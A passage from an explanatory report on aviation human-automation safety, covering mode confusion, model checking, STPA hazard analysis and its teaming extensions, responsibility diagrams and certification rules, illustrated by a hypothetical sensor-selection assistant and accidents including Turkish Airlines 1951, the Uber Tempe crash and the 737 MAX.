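A pilot may answer every warning promptly and still be wrong about what the automation is doing. Automated systems have *modes*, settings that change how they respond to the same input. *Mode confusion* occurs when the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. Engineers can look for it by modeling both the machine and the pilot's understanding of it, then searching for events after which the two models disagree.

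*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) demonstrates this with a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function to level the aircraft off there. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot began preparing to level off and disarmed the function because it was now in use. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which cancelled the levelling-off and left nothing armed to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

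Rushby assumed that a pilot might reasonably believe something simpler: once armed, the capture function stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot switches it off. The machine and the pilot's model agree as long as

pilot expects to level off = capture is armed, or the autopilot is in capture mode

Three events are enough to break this match.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
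|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms capture while climbing | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The model includes only whether the aircraft is near its target, not the altitude, the climb rate or the time, so a computer can explore every sequence of events. A test pilot in a simulator behaves more realistically but can try only a small fraction of those sequences. Rushby therefore recommends using the method to supplement experiments with people.

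The incident came from real crews, but nobody tested the mental model on them. Rushby argues that this matters less for finding designs likely to cause errors than for understanding a particular pilot. If a reasonable belief leads to a surprise, the design deserves attention even if only some pilots hold that belief. He also says he does not know whether his model of the autopilot is accurate, since he built it to explain the method.

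In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann studied a related problem and added the display to the comparison. Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 9,000 feet and the autopilot starts to level off at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, the controller tells the crew to go back down. If the pilot selects 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to it, but if the pilot selects 6,000, the aircraft keeps climbing indefinitely. The result depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the point where levelling-off began.

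One crew reported such an incident to NASA. They were climbing through 26,500 feet to 27,000 when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet.

Degani and Heymann found that neither the manual nor the pilots' training mentioned the hidden condition. Telling pilots about it would not have been enough, because the display did not show where levelling-off had begun. The pilot would have had to glance at the altitude at the exact moment the mode changed, then remember the figure. They concluded that the display needed to show that altitude or indicate whether the aircraft would level off. They built and validated their machine model with extensive simulator time. Their companion analysis,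 *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, used the aircraft manual for the pilot's side. A manual is good evidence of what an airline tells its pilots, but pilots may forget some of it or learn other things from experience.

The five-second takeover could create the same kind of confusion. A pilot who learned the original rule would believe that the sensor changes only after "agree". If this pilot doesn't answer a warning and the assistant switches, the aircraft will be using Lidar while the pilot believes it is using GPS. The takeover also has a hidden condition, much as selecting a lower altitude had two different results. When the pilot stays silent, the assistant switches sensors only if the error is in a certain range. A countdown on the display, followed by a message such as "changed to Lidar", would show the pilot which result to expect and which had occurred.

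Wang and Pinto (2023) write in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that extracting an accurate mental model from a person remains difficult. They describe a proposal to start with questionnaires, then repeatedly refine and check the model until it is the smallest one with which a pilot can operate the system safely. Instructors could then teach that specific model, but they would still have to test whether pilots remembered it.

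Experiments can show how pilots respond to a conflict that a formal model represents. In one simulator study, general aviation pilots faced three conflicts with the automation. All of them noticed the third conflict, but only one pilot said he had understood what the autopilot was doing. A property that requires only that the pilot notice the conflict would have held in that case.

### Generating the pilot's mistakes

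Pilots also make mistakes when they understand the system well. They skip a step, do it twice or press the wrong button. To study such mistakes, engineers can write a *task model*, which breaks an activity into smaller ones, down to single actions, and have a computer insert errors into it. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review this method and others for checking combinations of human and machine behaviour that designers would struggle to foresee. Bolton's dissertation, *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling*, combines task models, models of human error and model checking.

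For the sensor warning, a simple task model has three actions: read the alert, compare the proposed position with a landmark, and answer. Inserting one error at a time gives cases like these:

| Error | What happens | Does property 8 detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot never answers | GPS stays in use although Lidar is available | Yes |
| Pilot skips the landmark and agrees | The aircraft may change to a wrong Lidar position | No, if Lidar passes the agreement rule |
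| Pilot means "agree" but presses "disagree" | GPS stays in use | No, because the property excuses disagreement |

Ganeriwala and colleagues injected only the first of these errors. The third is also worth modelling because it leaves the aircraft relying on the faulty sensor and teaches the assistant to warn less often. Engineers could reduce the risk by having the assistant repeat the answer back, as pilots do with a clearance.

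The number of cases grows quickly. If a pilot can perform each action correctly, omit it, repeat it or replace it with another, a task with ten actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Allowing at most one error leaves 31, and allowing at most two leaves 436. Such a limit keeps the analysis manageable but excludes accidents that happen only when the pilot makes more errors. A distracted pilot may well make several, because a single interruption can cause them all.

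The psychologist Erik Hollnagel classified mistakes by their visible form. Wang and Pinto report that several research groups have generated errors from his classification and used model checkers to find out whether those errors violated a system's requirements. This method can show that skipping the landmark is dangerous, but not why a pilot would skip it. Models of how people think can produce errors from their causes, such as a forgotten goal, but they are more complex and harder to verify.

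An engineer can write a task model from a procedure and take the errors from a list, without studying any pilots, so the method can be used early in a design, before a simulator exists. But the result doesn't distinguish an omission that happens once in ten flights from one that happens once in a million. According to Wang and Pinto, later work adds probabilities and can check whether the chance of a failure within a given time stays below a limit. Those probabilities have to come from people doing the task, and perhaps nobody has measured them for a new kind of assistant.

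### What the pilot knows

Omitting a check is a different failure from not knowing that there is anything to check. Some researchers describe the second in *epistemic logic*, which adds a symbol for knowledge to ordinary logic. Write *p* for "GPS is reliable" and *Kp* for "the pilot knows that GPS is reliable". Nobody can know something false, so if GPS has drifted, the pilot does not know *p*:

¬Kp

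A pilot who is aware of this will look for more evidence. But a pilot who trusts the display believes that GPS is reliable, and believes that they know it. That pilot does not know *p*, and does not know that they do not know it:

¬Kp and ¬K¬Kp

Many standard versions of the logic assume that people always know what they do not know, so they cannot represent a pilot who is unaware of not knowing the state of the aircraft. Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe's *agent safety logic* represents both knowledge and belief and combines them with safety rules based on the flight manual. Wang and Pinto report that it captures the pilot's situation, which they describe as increasingly common in aviation.

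The case study for this logic was Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable. Wang and Pinto describe another logic, with degrees of belief, that researchers applied to the same accident. Like the investigators, those researchers concluded that the pilots did not believe any of the signals from their displays just before the crash. The pilot with the drifting GPS has the opposite problem of trusting the instruments too much. A warning addresses that problem, but it may do little for pilots who distrust their displays, since they may not believe the warning either.

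The logic lets a designer separate what the assistant has displayed from what the pilot knows. The original contracts don't represent the pilot taking in a warning before answering it. With a symbol for knowledge, the designer could require that the pilot know which sensor is in use before the assistant treats the pilot's silence as permission.

In the usual versions of these logics, a person who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, a problem philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Suppose the display shows positions of 400, 900 and 0 metres, and the pilot knows that a reliable sensor must be within 30 metres of another. In these logics, the pilot then knows that no sensor is reliable and that the recommendation to use Lidar is unfounded. A real pilot flying between buildings might read all three numbers and never draw those conclusions. Researchers have proposed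 several weaker logics that allow for this, but Wang and Pinto found little work applying logics of knowledge to human operators and few tools to support it.

Matching a past accident is also an easier test than predicting what pilots will believe about a new system. To test such a prediction for the sensor assistant, researchers could stop a simulated descent a few seconds after a takeover, blank the displays and ask each pilot which sensor the aircraft is using, why it changed and what would make it change again.

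## Hazard analysis for gaps and overlaps

Ganeriwala and colleagues included a pilot's silence in their model as a possible fault, so they were able to find out what happens when it occurs. Model checking cannot reveal a fault that its users left out of the model. Engineers look for such faults through *hazard analysis*, starting from the accidents they want to prevent and searching for ways a design could lead to them.

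### The four steps of STPA

Many older hazard analysis methods identify parts that could fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also identifies ways an accident could happen when every part works as designed. In their handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected reverse thrust as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. Instead the aircraft sped up and eventually hit a highway embankment.

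An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, such as an aircraft flying too close to a building. A faulty GPS is only a possible cause of that hazard, and an analyst who starts from it could overlook other causes.
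2. *Draw the control structure.* This diagram shows who commands what, and what feedback each controller gets. In the sensor example, the pilot answers the assistant's warnings, the assistant selects the sensor, and the display shows the pilot the result.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* The analyst takes each command and asks when giving it, or failing to give it, would lead to a hazard.
4. *Find the loss scenarios.* The analyst explains how each unsafe action could come about, and how a correct command could fail to take effect.

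Leveson and Thomas divide unsafe control actions into four types.

| Type | Example from the sensor assistant |
|---|---|
| Missing | The assistant does not change to Lidar although GPS is unreliable and Lidar is good |
| Given in the wrong situation | The assistant changes to Lidar when Lidar is unreliable |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant changes to Lidar only after the aircraft has descended among the buildings |
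| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The assistant stops comparing the sensors before the aircraft has landed |

The last type applies only to actions that continue over time. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aerodrome that keeps an electric air taxi holding too long when its battery is nearly empty.

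Engineers can reverse an unsafe action to get a requirement, such as "the assistant must not change to Lidar when Lidar is unreliable". To meet it, they need to know why the assistant might make that change, and loss scenarios describe the possible causes. Many scenarios involve a controller with a wrong picture of the situation. In one of the handbook's examples, an automatic brake controller does not brake after landing because its software registers the aircraft as already stopped. This can happen because the wheel-speed signal can drop briefly to zero during anti-skid braking while the aircraft is still moving. A pilot can also have a wrong picture of the situation, for example by believing that the assistant has tested the Lidar when it has not.

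STPA considers the worst case, so analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists. For example, they list the failure of the automatic brakes even though the pilots can brake by hand. Engineers who follow this rule cannot ignore a missing Lidar test just because the pilot will look out of the window.

### Commands that are safe on their own

Analysts normally look for unsafe actions one controller at a time. This is enough to find the missing Lidar test, because it is dangerous for the assistant to switch to Lidar when Lidar is unreliable, whatever the pilot does. The method works less well when each command is safe on its own and only the combination is dangerous.

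Suppose GPS has drifted, while Lidar and the inertial unit are both good. The pilot selects the inertial unit, and a moment later the assistant switches to Lidar. Either choice would have been fine, but the pilot still believes the aircraft is using the inertial unit and will see no reason to act if the Lidar then fails.

Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers act on the same process in parallel, responsibility can become diffuse and each may make assumptions about what the other is doing. An MIT thesis, *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014), addressed one form of this problem by comparing the STPA results for three driver-assistance systems. It found conflicts that would have prevented the three from working together on the road.

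### Searching the combinations

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, extends STPA to teams of people and machines. The extended method, STPA-Teaming, begins by describing the team along seven dimensions. The right-hand column applies them to the sensor example.

| Dimension | Possibilities | Pilot and sensor assistant |
|---|---|---|
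| Types of controller | Humans, machines or both | One of each |
| Hierarchy | Supervisor, peers or a mixture | The pilot supervises |
| Intent | Cooperative, adversarial or mixed | Cooperative |
| Connectivity | All members linked, some linked, or none | Linked through the display |
| Information exchange | Messages, observation or neither | Warnings and answers |
| Roles | Fixed in advance, changing or improvised | Fixed, until the assistant takes over from a silent pilot |
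| Origins | Designed together, or meeting in operation | Designed together |

Kopeikin also identified nine ways in which team members interact. They keep their understanding of the situation consistent, coordinate with peers, share authority, transfer authority, and help each other complete control loops, for example by supplying feedback that a colleague lacks. The other four are changes during operation in who has authority, who ranks above whom, who belongs to the team, and who is connected to whom.

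*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature to see whether designers use such arrangements. The systems included drone light shows, formation flights and ground stations that assist a single pilot. All nine kinds of interaction appeared, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than systems in use. The sample came mostly from writing about teamwork, according to Neogi and colleagues, so it probably overstates how common such arrangements are in aerospace generally.

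To search for dangerous combinations, the analyst starts by listing the possible combinations of commands in a table. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the analyst asks in what situation each would be dangerous. Another table covers timing. Either controller can go first, and each can be starting or ending an action, which gives eight orderings, such as "the assistant stops monitoring the Lidar before the pilot starts".

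Kopeikin designed the search to cover gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. The sensor example could contain all four.

| Problem | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| Gap | Neither the pilot nor the assistant checks the Lidar |
| Overlap | The pilot selects the inertial unit while the assistant changes to Lidar |
| Transfer | The assistant stops monitoring the Lidar once it has recommended it, and the Lidar fails before the pilot looks |
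| Authority mismatch | The assistant changes sensors after five seconds of silence, but the pilot still answers for the aircraft's position |

The tables grow quickly: three controllers with four commands each have 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, before the analyst considers timing. Kopeikin's algorithm keeps the number manageable through abstraction, examining broad groups before individual combinations. For example, an analyst could first ask only whether anyone on the team gives each command. With two controllers and two commands, this reduces 16 combinations to four groups. If the only dangerous group is the one in which nobody gives either command, the analyst can set aside the other 15 combinations.

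Abstraction can also hide unsafe combinations. For example, "somebody changes the sensor" covers both a change by the assistant alone and conflicting changes by the pilot and the assistant, so a group that looks safe may contain an overlap. Neogi and colleagues point out that examining the groups in more detail can expose these combinations.

After identifying a dangerous combination, the analyst explains how it could happen, starting with each controller's own decisions and then the interactions between them. Kopeikin and colleagues mention a person who approves plans for a group of drones. If the planning software updates its proposal too often, the person has to keep restarting the review and may approve a plan that no longer serves the mission. The frequent updates make the human check ineffective, even though the person and the software are both doing their jobs.

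Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a system of cooperating crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis can find more causes even if it uses the same method as the first. The evidence would be stronger if separate teams had analysed the system with and without the extension. Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, later applied the extension to an early design for laser links between aircraft and also found scenarios that arose from flawed coordination.

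### The unchecked Lidar as a table

For the sensor assistant, the important actions are the two checks on the Lidar. Each party either makes its check or does not, and the Lidar is either good or bad, which gives eight cases.

| Assistant tests the Lidar | Pilot checks the Lidar | If the Lidar is good | If the Lidar is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safe change, though the second check takes time | No change, and each check backs up the other |
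| Yes | No | Safe change | The assistant does not recommend it |
| No | Yes | Safe change | The pilot rejects it |
| No | No | Safe change, by luck | The aircraft follows a wrong position |

Only one of the eight cases is dangerous, so ordinary experience may never reveal it. Suppose the Lidar is bad in one of every 100 changes and nobody ever checks it. The chance that 50 test flights, with one change each, all go well is

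0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The team would therefore have about a 60% chance of finishing the tests without seeing the problem. The table shows it immediately.

The table assumes that every check works, but the assistant's test passes a faulty Lidar that shares an error with GPS, and the pilot's check does not work in cloud. An analyst who allows for these failures has to mark more cases as dangerous, including some with a "yes" in both of the first two columns.

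The situation in the bottom row can also arise in two ways. Either nobody has the job of checking the Lidar, or the pilot has the job and skips it. Better-written duties would fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Schiphol airport near Amsterdam with three pilots in the cockpit. The plane had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter, and the autopilot used the right one.

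The left altimeter read −8 feet when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found that this reading put the autothrottle into the mode it uses just before touchdown, so it reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot had the correct height and kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose. Reducing power is normal at touchdown and raising the nose is a normal way to hold a path, but the combination in mid-air made the aircraft lose speed.

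The pilots did not notice until the stall warning went off at about 460 feet. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up close to the runway, so it had to descend steeply to join the normal path. The steep descent hid the fault because pilots expect idle power at that point, and the late approach gave them more to do. The aircraft stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people aboard.

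We can analyze this accident with the same kind of table by replacing the assistant's test with a comparison of the altimeters, and the landmark with the crew's monitoring of speed.

| Autothrottle compares the altimeters | Crew notices the loss of speed | If the left altimeter is good | If it reads −8 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Normal approach | The software detects the fault, with the crew as backup |
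| Yes | No | Normal approach | The software detects the fault |
| No | Yes | Normal approach | The crew restores power |
| No | No | Normal approach | Speed falls until the stall warning |

The autothrottle on this aircraft did not compare the altimeters, so the crew had to catch any faulty reading. The flight recorder showed that the fault had appeared on two of the aircraft's previous eight landings, and that both times the crew took over and added power. Those flights belong in the third row and the accident in the fourth.

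The written division of work clearly assigned speed monitoring to the pilots. A gap opened in practice because they did not monitor it on this approach and the design had no other check. A table of assigned duties would not have shown this hazard. To find it, an analyst would have had to ask what happens if the crew misses the loss of speed, and what might cause all three pilots to miss it at once.

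A transfer of control also failed in the last seconds. When the stall warning began, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over the controls. The autothrottle, still on, pulled the levers back to idle before the captain pushed them forward again. Kopeikin's timing table includes this ordering, in which one controller stops an action before another starts it.

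The accident illustrates the method well but is a weak test of it, because anyone who draws the table after the crash already knows which altimeter failed and which check to put in each column. Before the crash, the analyst would have had to pick this combination out of hundreds involving other instruments and modes.

### Coordination in a drone course

Another extension, STPA-Coordination, lists nine elements a team needs to work together, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. The analyst asks what could happen if each were missing. For the sensor assistant, an analyst asking about predictability would quickly identify the five-second takeover as a problem, because a pilot who does not know when the assistant will act alone cannot plan around it.

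*Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to teams of people and autonomous systems. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) then used it on a five-day Norwegian military course for drone operators. Trainees managed up to three drones at a time and alternated between mission operator, who assigned the drones' tasks, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers studied voice recordings, system messages and debriefings.

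The researchers found that operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, especially when the two were swapping roles, and this delayed some tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful but could overwhelm an operator managing several drones, who then missed other information. Operators were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue a task. The researchers recommended displays that show who has command authority, and training with more realistic scenarios.

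Role-swapping could cause similar trouble in a cockpit. If the assistant displays "change to Lidar", the pilot should be able to tell whether it is asking for permission or announcing what it is about to do.

Stensrud and colleagues write that the method achieved a completeness that ad hoc methods could not, but they do not report trying an ad hoc method on the same course. They also began with problems that observers had already seen. The study therefore shows that analysts can use STPA-Coordination to organise known problems and turn them into recommendations. It is weaker evidence that they can use it to predict problems in a system nobody has operated yet.

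### Taking each exchange in turn

Engineers have long used *failure-mode analysis*, in which they list the parts of a machine, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) apply the same idea to every exchange between a person and an AI system. The analyst draws the activities of both in parallel lanes and marks each point where information crosses from one lane to the other. For each crossing, the analyst adapts a general list of failures to the application and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

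The list takes the form of questions. Some concern the person's intent, such as whether they are using the output as the designer meant, misusing it or ignoring it. Others concern the machine's output:

- *Accuracy*: how likely is an acceptable answer?
- *Bias*: do the unacceptable answers follow a pattern?
- *Variability*: does the same input always produce the same answer?
- *Stability*: can a small change in the input cause a large change in the answer?
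- *Uncertainty*: does the system take account of its confidence and report it?
- *Robustness*: does performance decline gradually near the edge of the conditions the designers planned for?

Their example is a hypothetical assistant that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. An incident in December 2023 inspired it, in which a busy controller missed an opportunity to land an aircraft earlier after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. The analysts find that the assistant's recommendation might change too often, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. A controller who cannot understand the recommendations may start ignoring them all, or may accept one anyway.

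The stability question can help analysts find a problem with the sensor assistant's warning. Suppose the permitted difference between sensors is 30 metres and GPS differs from both of the others by amounts that alternate between 29 and 31 metres. The warning would appear and disappear every few moments, and the pilot might learn to ignore it. Checking the nine team properties would not reveal this problem, because the assistant can still follow its contract at every step while the warning flickers. Engineers can prevent the flickering by starting the warning above 30 metres and cancelling it only below, say, 25.

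The method can miss gaps because the analyst looks at exchanges already in the diagram. If the assistant never tells the pilot whether it has tested the Lidar, there is no message to examine. Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are not exhaustive, and they intend the method to supplement conventional safety engineering and human factors research.

### Who was supposed to be watching

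None of these methods focuses on who should be responsible for each task. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, address this with diagrams made of statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". The actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and the occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission. The analyst then looks for failures using prompts such as "unassigned", "duplicated" and "not communicated", which are adapted from earlier research.

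The researchers distinguish four senses of responsibility. *Role responsibility* means having a task or duty, *causal responsibility* means having helped bring about an outcome, *legal responsibility* means being liable for it, and *moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame. An assistant that recommends a bad Lidar could have role and causal responsibility without being liable or deserving blame, and the pilot could be liable without having caused the error.

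One of their two case studies is a collision in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms.

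The Board's findings can be arranged by task.

| Task | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the pedestrian and predict her path | Driving software | It did neither correctly |
| Brake in an emergency | Software and operator | Neither braked in time |
| Watch the road | Operator | The operator was looking at a phone |
| Make sure operators stay attentive | Uber | Managers rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars |
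| Oversee tests on public roads | State of Arizona | Oversight was insufficient |

In practice, the operator was the only protection in a sudden emergency, even though emergency braking was assigned to two people or systems. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the test software was driving, and that software could not brake immediately. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one some months earlier, so nobody was there to notice that the operator had stopped watching.

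The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than the accidents at Überlingen and off Western Australia do. However, unlike the Qantas pilots, the operator had a clear duty and time to carry it out.

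Ryan and colleagues want developers to draw such diagrams during design, partly to protect operators from unfair blame. A diagram could have shown Uber how much depended on one person's attention, but the company would still have needed separate evidence about how long a person can watch a car drive itself before their attention drifts.

### What a proof leaves out

Engineers can use hazard analysis to check the model that a proof assumes is correct. Cody Fleming's group at Iowa State University built another extension, STPA+, for this purpose. Neogi and colleagues summarise the group's reasoning as follows: if engineers left a dangerous scenario out of the model, they cannot rely on verification of that model as evidence of safety. STPA+ has separate methods for three sources of omission, and the sensor assistant provides an example of each.

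| Source of the omission | Example from the sensor assistant |
|---|---|
| Incorrect safety constraint | The contract treats a sensor as reliable if it is close to one other, even if the two share an error |
| Improperly constrained process model | The model leaves out brief recoveries of GPS between buildings |
| Inadequately designed controller | The program recommends a sensor without testing it |

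An analyst who starts from the hazard of an aircraft being too close to a building has reason to ask how two sensors could report the same wrong position.

The two kinds of work fit together. An analyst who finds the dangerous row in the Lidar table can turn it into a new team property:

change to sensor *s* → the assistant has tested *s*, or the pilot has checked *s*

Engineers would first have to add sensor checks to the model. If neither contract requires a check, a model checker will then return a sequence in which the aircraft switches to an unchecked sensor. If either contract requires one, the checker can prove that this gap never occurs in the model, which a table cannot do.

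### How much depends on the analyst

All of these methods could find the untested Lidar, provided that the analyst asks the right question.

| Method | Starts from | Finds the untested Lidar if the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Each command | Considers a change to a bad Lidar |
| STPA-Teaming | Combinations of actions | Lists both checks as actions |
| STPA-Coordination | What a team needs | Asks what each party knows about the other's checks |
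| Exchange analysis | Each message | Asks whether the recommendation could be wrong |
| Responsibility diagram | Tasks and actors | Lists the check as a task |

STPA depends least on foresight in this case, because changing sensors is an obvious command and the method requires the analyst to ask when that command would be unsafe. STPA-Teaming and responsibility diagrams describe the gap more precisely, but only if someone has already thought of the check.

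Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison with older methods, it identified all the accident causes the older methods did, plus many more, at much lower cost. They say that in some cases the system had already had an accident the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. Such cases are a good test because the analysts could not use hindsight. But Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on it. Counting causes also favours a method that produces long lists, whether or not the extra items matter.

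Hazard analysis can produce long lists that take work to get through. El Badaoui and colleagues found 318 unsafe control actions in the operation of electric air taxis and ranked 110 of them as high priority. They acknowledge that such rankings can differ between stakeholders. In their scheme, which a regulator and several companies agreed on in workshops, a complete loss of customer satisfaction scores 16 out of 20 for severity, while serious damage to an aircraft scores 13 and minor injuries score 10. They also varied the experts' scores at random to see how much the rankings changed. This test can show that a ranking is unstable, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

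STPA can also be slow to use. At an MIT workshop, a flight-test team had little trouble with losses, hazards and control structures, but did not know where to start with unsafe control actions, struggled to agree on them, and took so long that people lost interest (Wijayratne, 2024). Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but the team found that it could make a case for putting a single action under several of them. The team also asked "Are we done?", and analysts cannot tell from the completeness of the types whether they have thought of every situation in which a command could be dangerous.

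## What certification rules require

After finishing its hazard analysis, the manufacturer of a new type of civil aircraft still needs a type certificate before the aircraft can enter service. To get one, it must show an aviation authority that the design meets the rules. Those rules already divide work between the crew and the equipment, though seldom explicitly. Neogi and colleagues point out that the rules are all based on the assumption that an aircraft is a tool used by pilots who are responsible for its safe operation.

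### The crew that the rules assume

Two US rules for large aeroplanes matter most here, and other aircraft have similar ones. The first, 14 CFR 25.1302, covers equipment that pilots use in flight. Its behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and pilots must be able to intervene in a way suited to the task. As far as practicable, the design must also let trained pilots manage foreseeable mistakes.

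The later version of the sensor assistant might not easily qualify as predictable. The manufacturer would have to show that pilots could anticipate when it will change sensors without an answer from them, and which moderate errors will trigger a warning.

The second rule, 25.1309, covers failures. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be, and the aircraft must alert the crew to dangerous ones. Manufacturers can show compliance by following two industry standards, ARP4754B on developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety. Analysts describe how each function could fail, how the failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard, and how they expect the crew to respond. They then grade the failure by severity, and FAA guidance sets a maximum average rate for each grade.

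| Grade | Typical effect | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a much smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to perform reliably, or a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

The response that analysts expect can change the grade. Suppose a sensor fault puts an aircraft into a dive that an alert pilot can easily stop. If the analysts count on the pilot, they may grade the fault as major and accept it once in 100,000 hours. But if one pilot in 100 does not respond in time, the crash rate is

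10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

which is 100 times the catastrophic limit. To stay within the limit, no more than one pilot in 10,000 could fail to respond. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 simulator trials without a single failure, so in practice engineers have to rely partly on judgement.

A failure's severity grade also affects the design. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one. An optimistic assumption about how the pilot will respond can lower the grade from catastrophic to major, which can remove the need for a second sensor.

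### The 737 MAX

Boeing made an assumption of this kind about the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS function lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail when the angle of attack became too high. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major. It expected pilots to recognise the movement, pull back on the control column, reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, and turn off the electric trim if the problem continued.

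On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. More than 20 times, MCAS lowered the nose and the captain raised it again. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. That crew did turn off the electric trim, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. The electric trim later came back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people aboard died.

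In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor fault behind the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the airline pilots had to solve several problems at once instead of the single one the test pilots faced. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew were wrong even though they had followed industry guidelines.

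In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. One slow response can't establish a failure rate, but it was a good reason to test more pilots with all the warnings sounding.

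The original MCAS also did not compare the two sensors, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so before the first crash pilots had no reason to watch for it. The redesigned version, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column.

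After the accidents, aviation authorities asked the safety assessment and human factors committees of SAE, the engineering society that publishes the two standards, to deal with assumptions about people. By May 2025, according to Neogi and colleagues, a subcommittee had begun drafting reports on how safety assessment and human factors specialists should work together. Manufacturers study crew responses by their own methods, but the industry had no established document on how to validate them or what evidence would justify them.

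New kinds of assistant will make the lack of evidence about how pilots respond more serious. Analysts can often justify an expected pilot response by pointing to decades of similar flights, but no such record exists for a pilot who must notice that an assistant has chosen a bad Lidar. Neogi and colleagues expect that this evidence will have to come from new research.

### Europe's levels of AI

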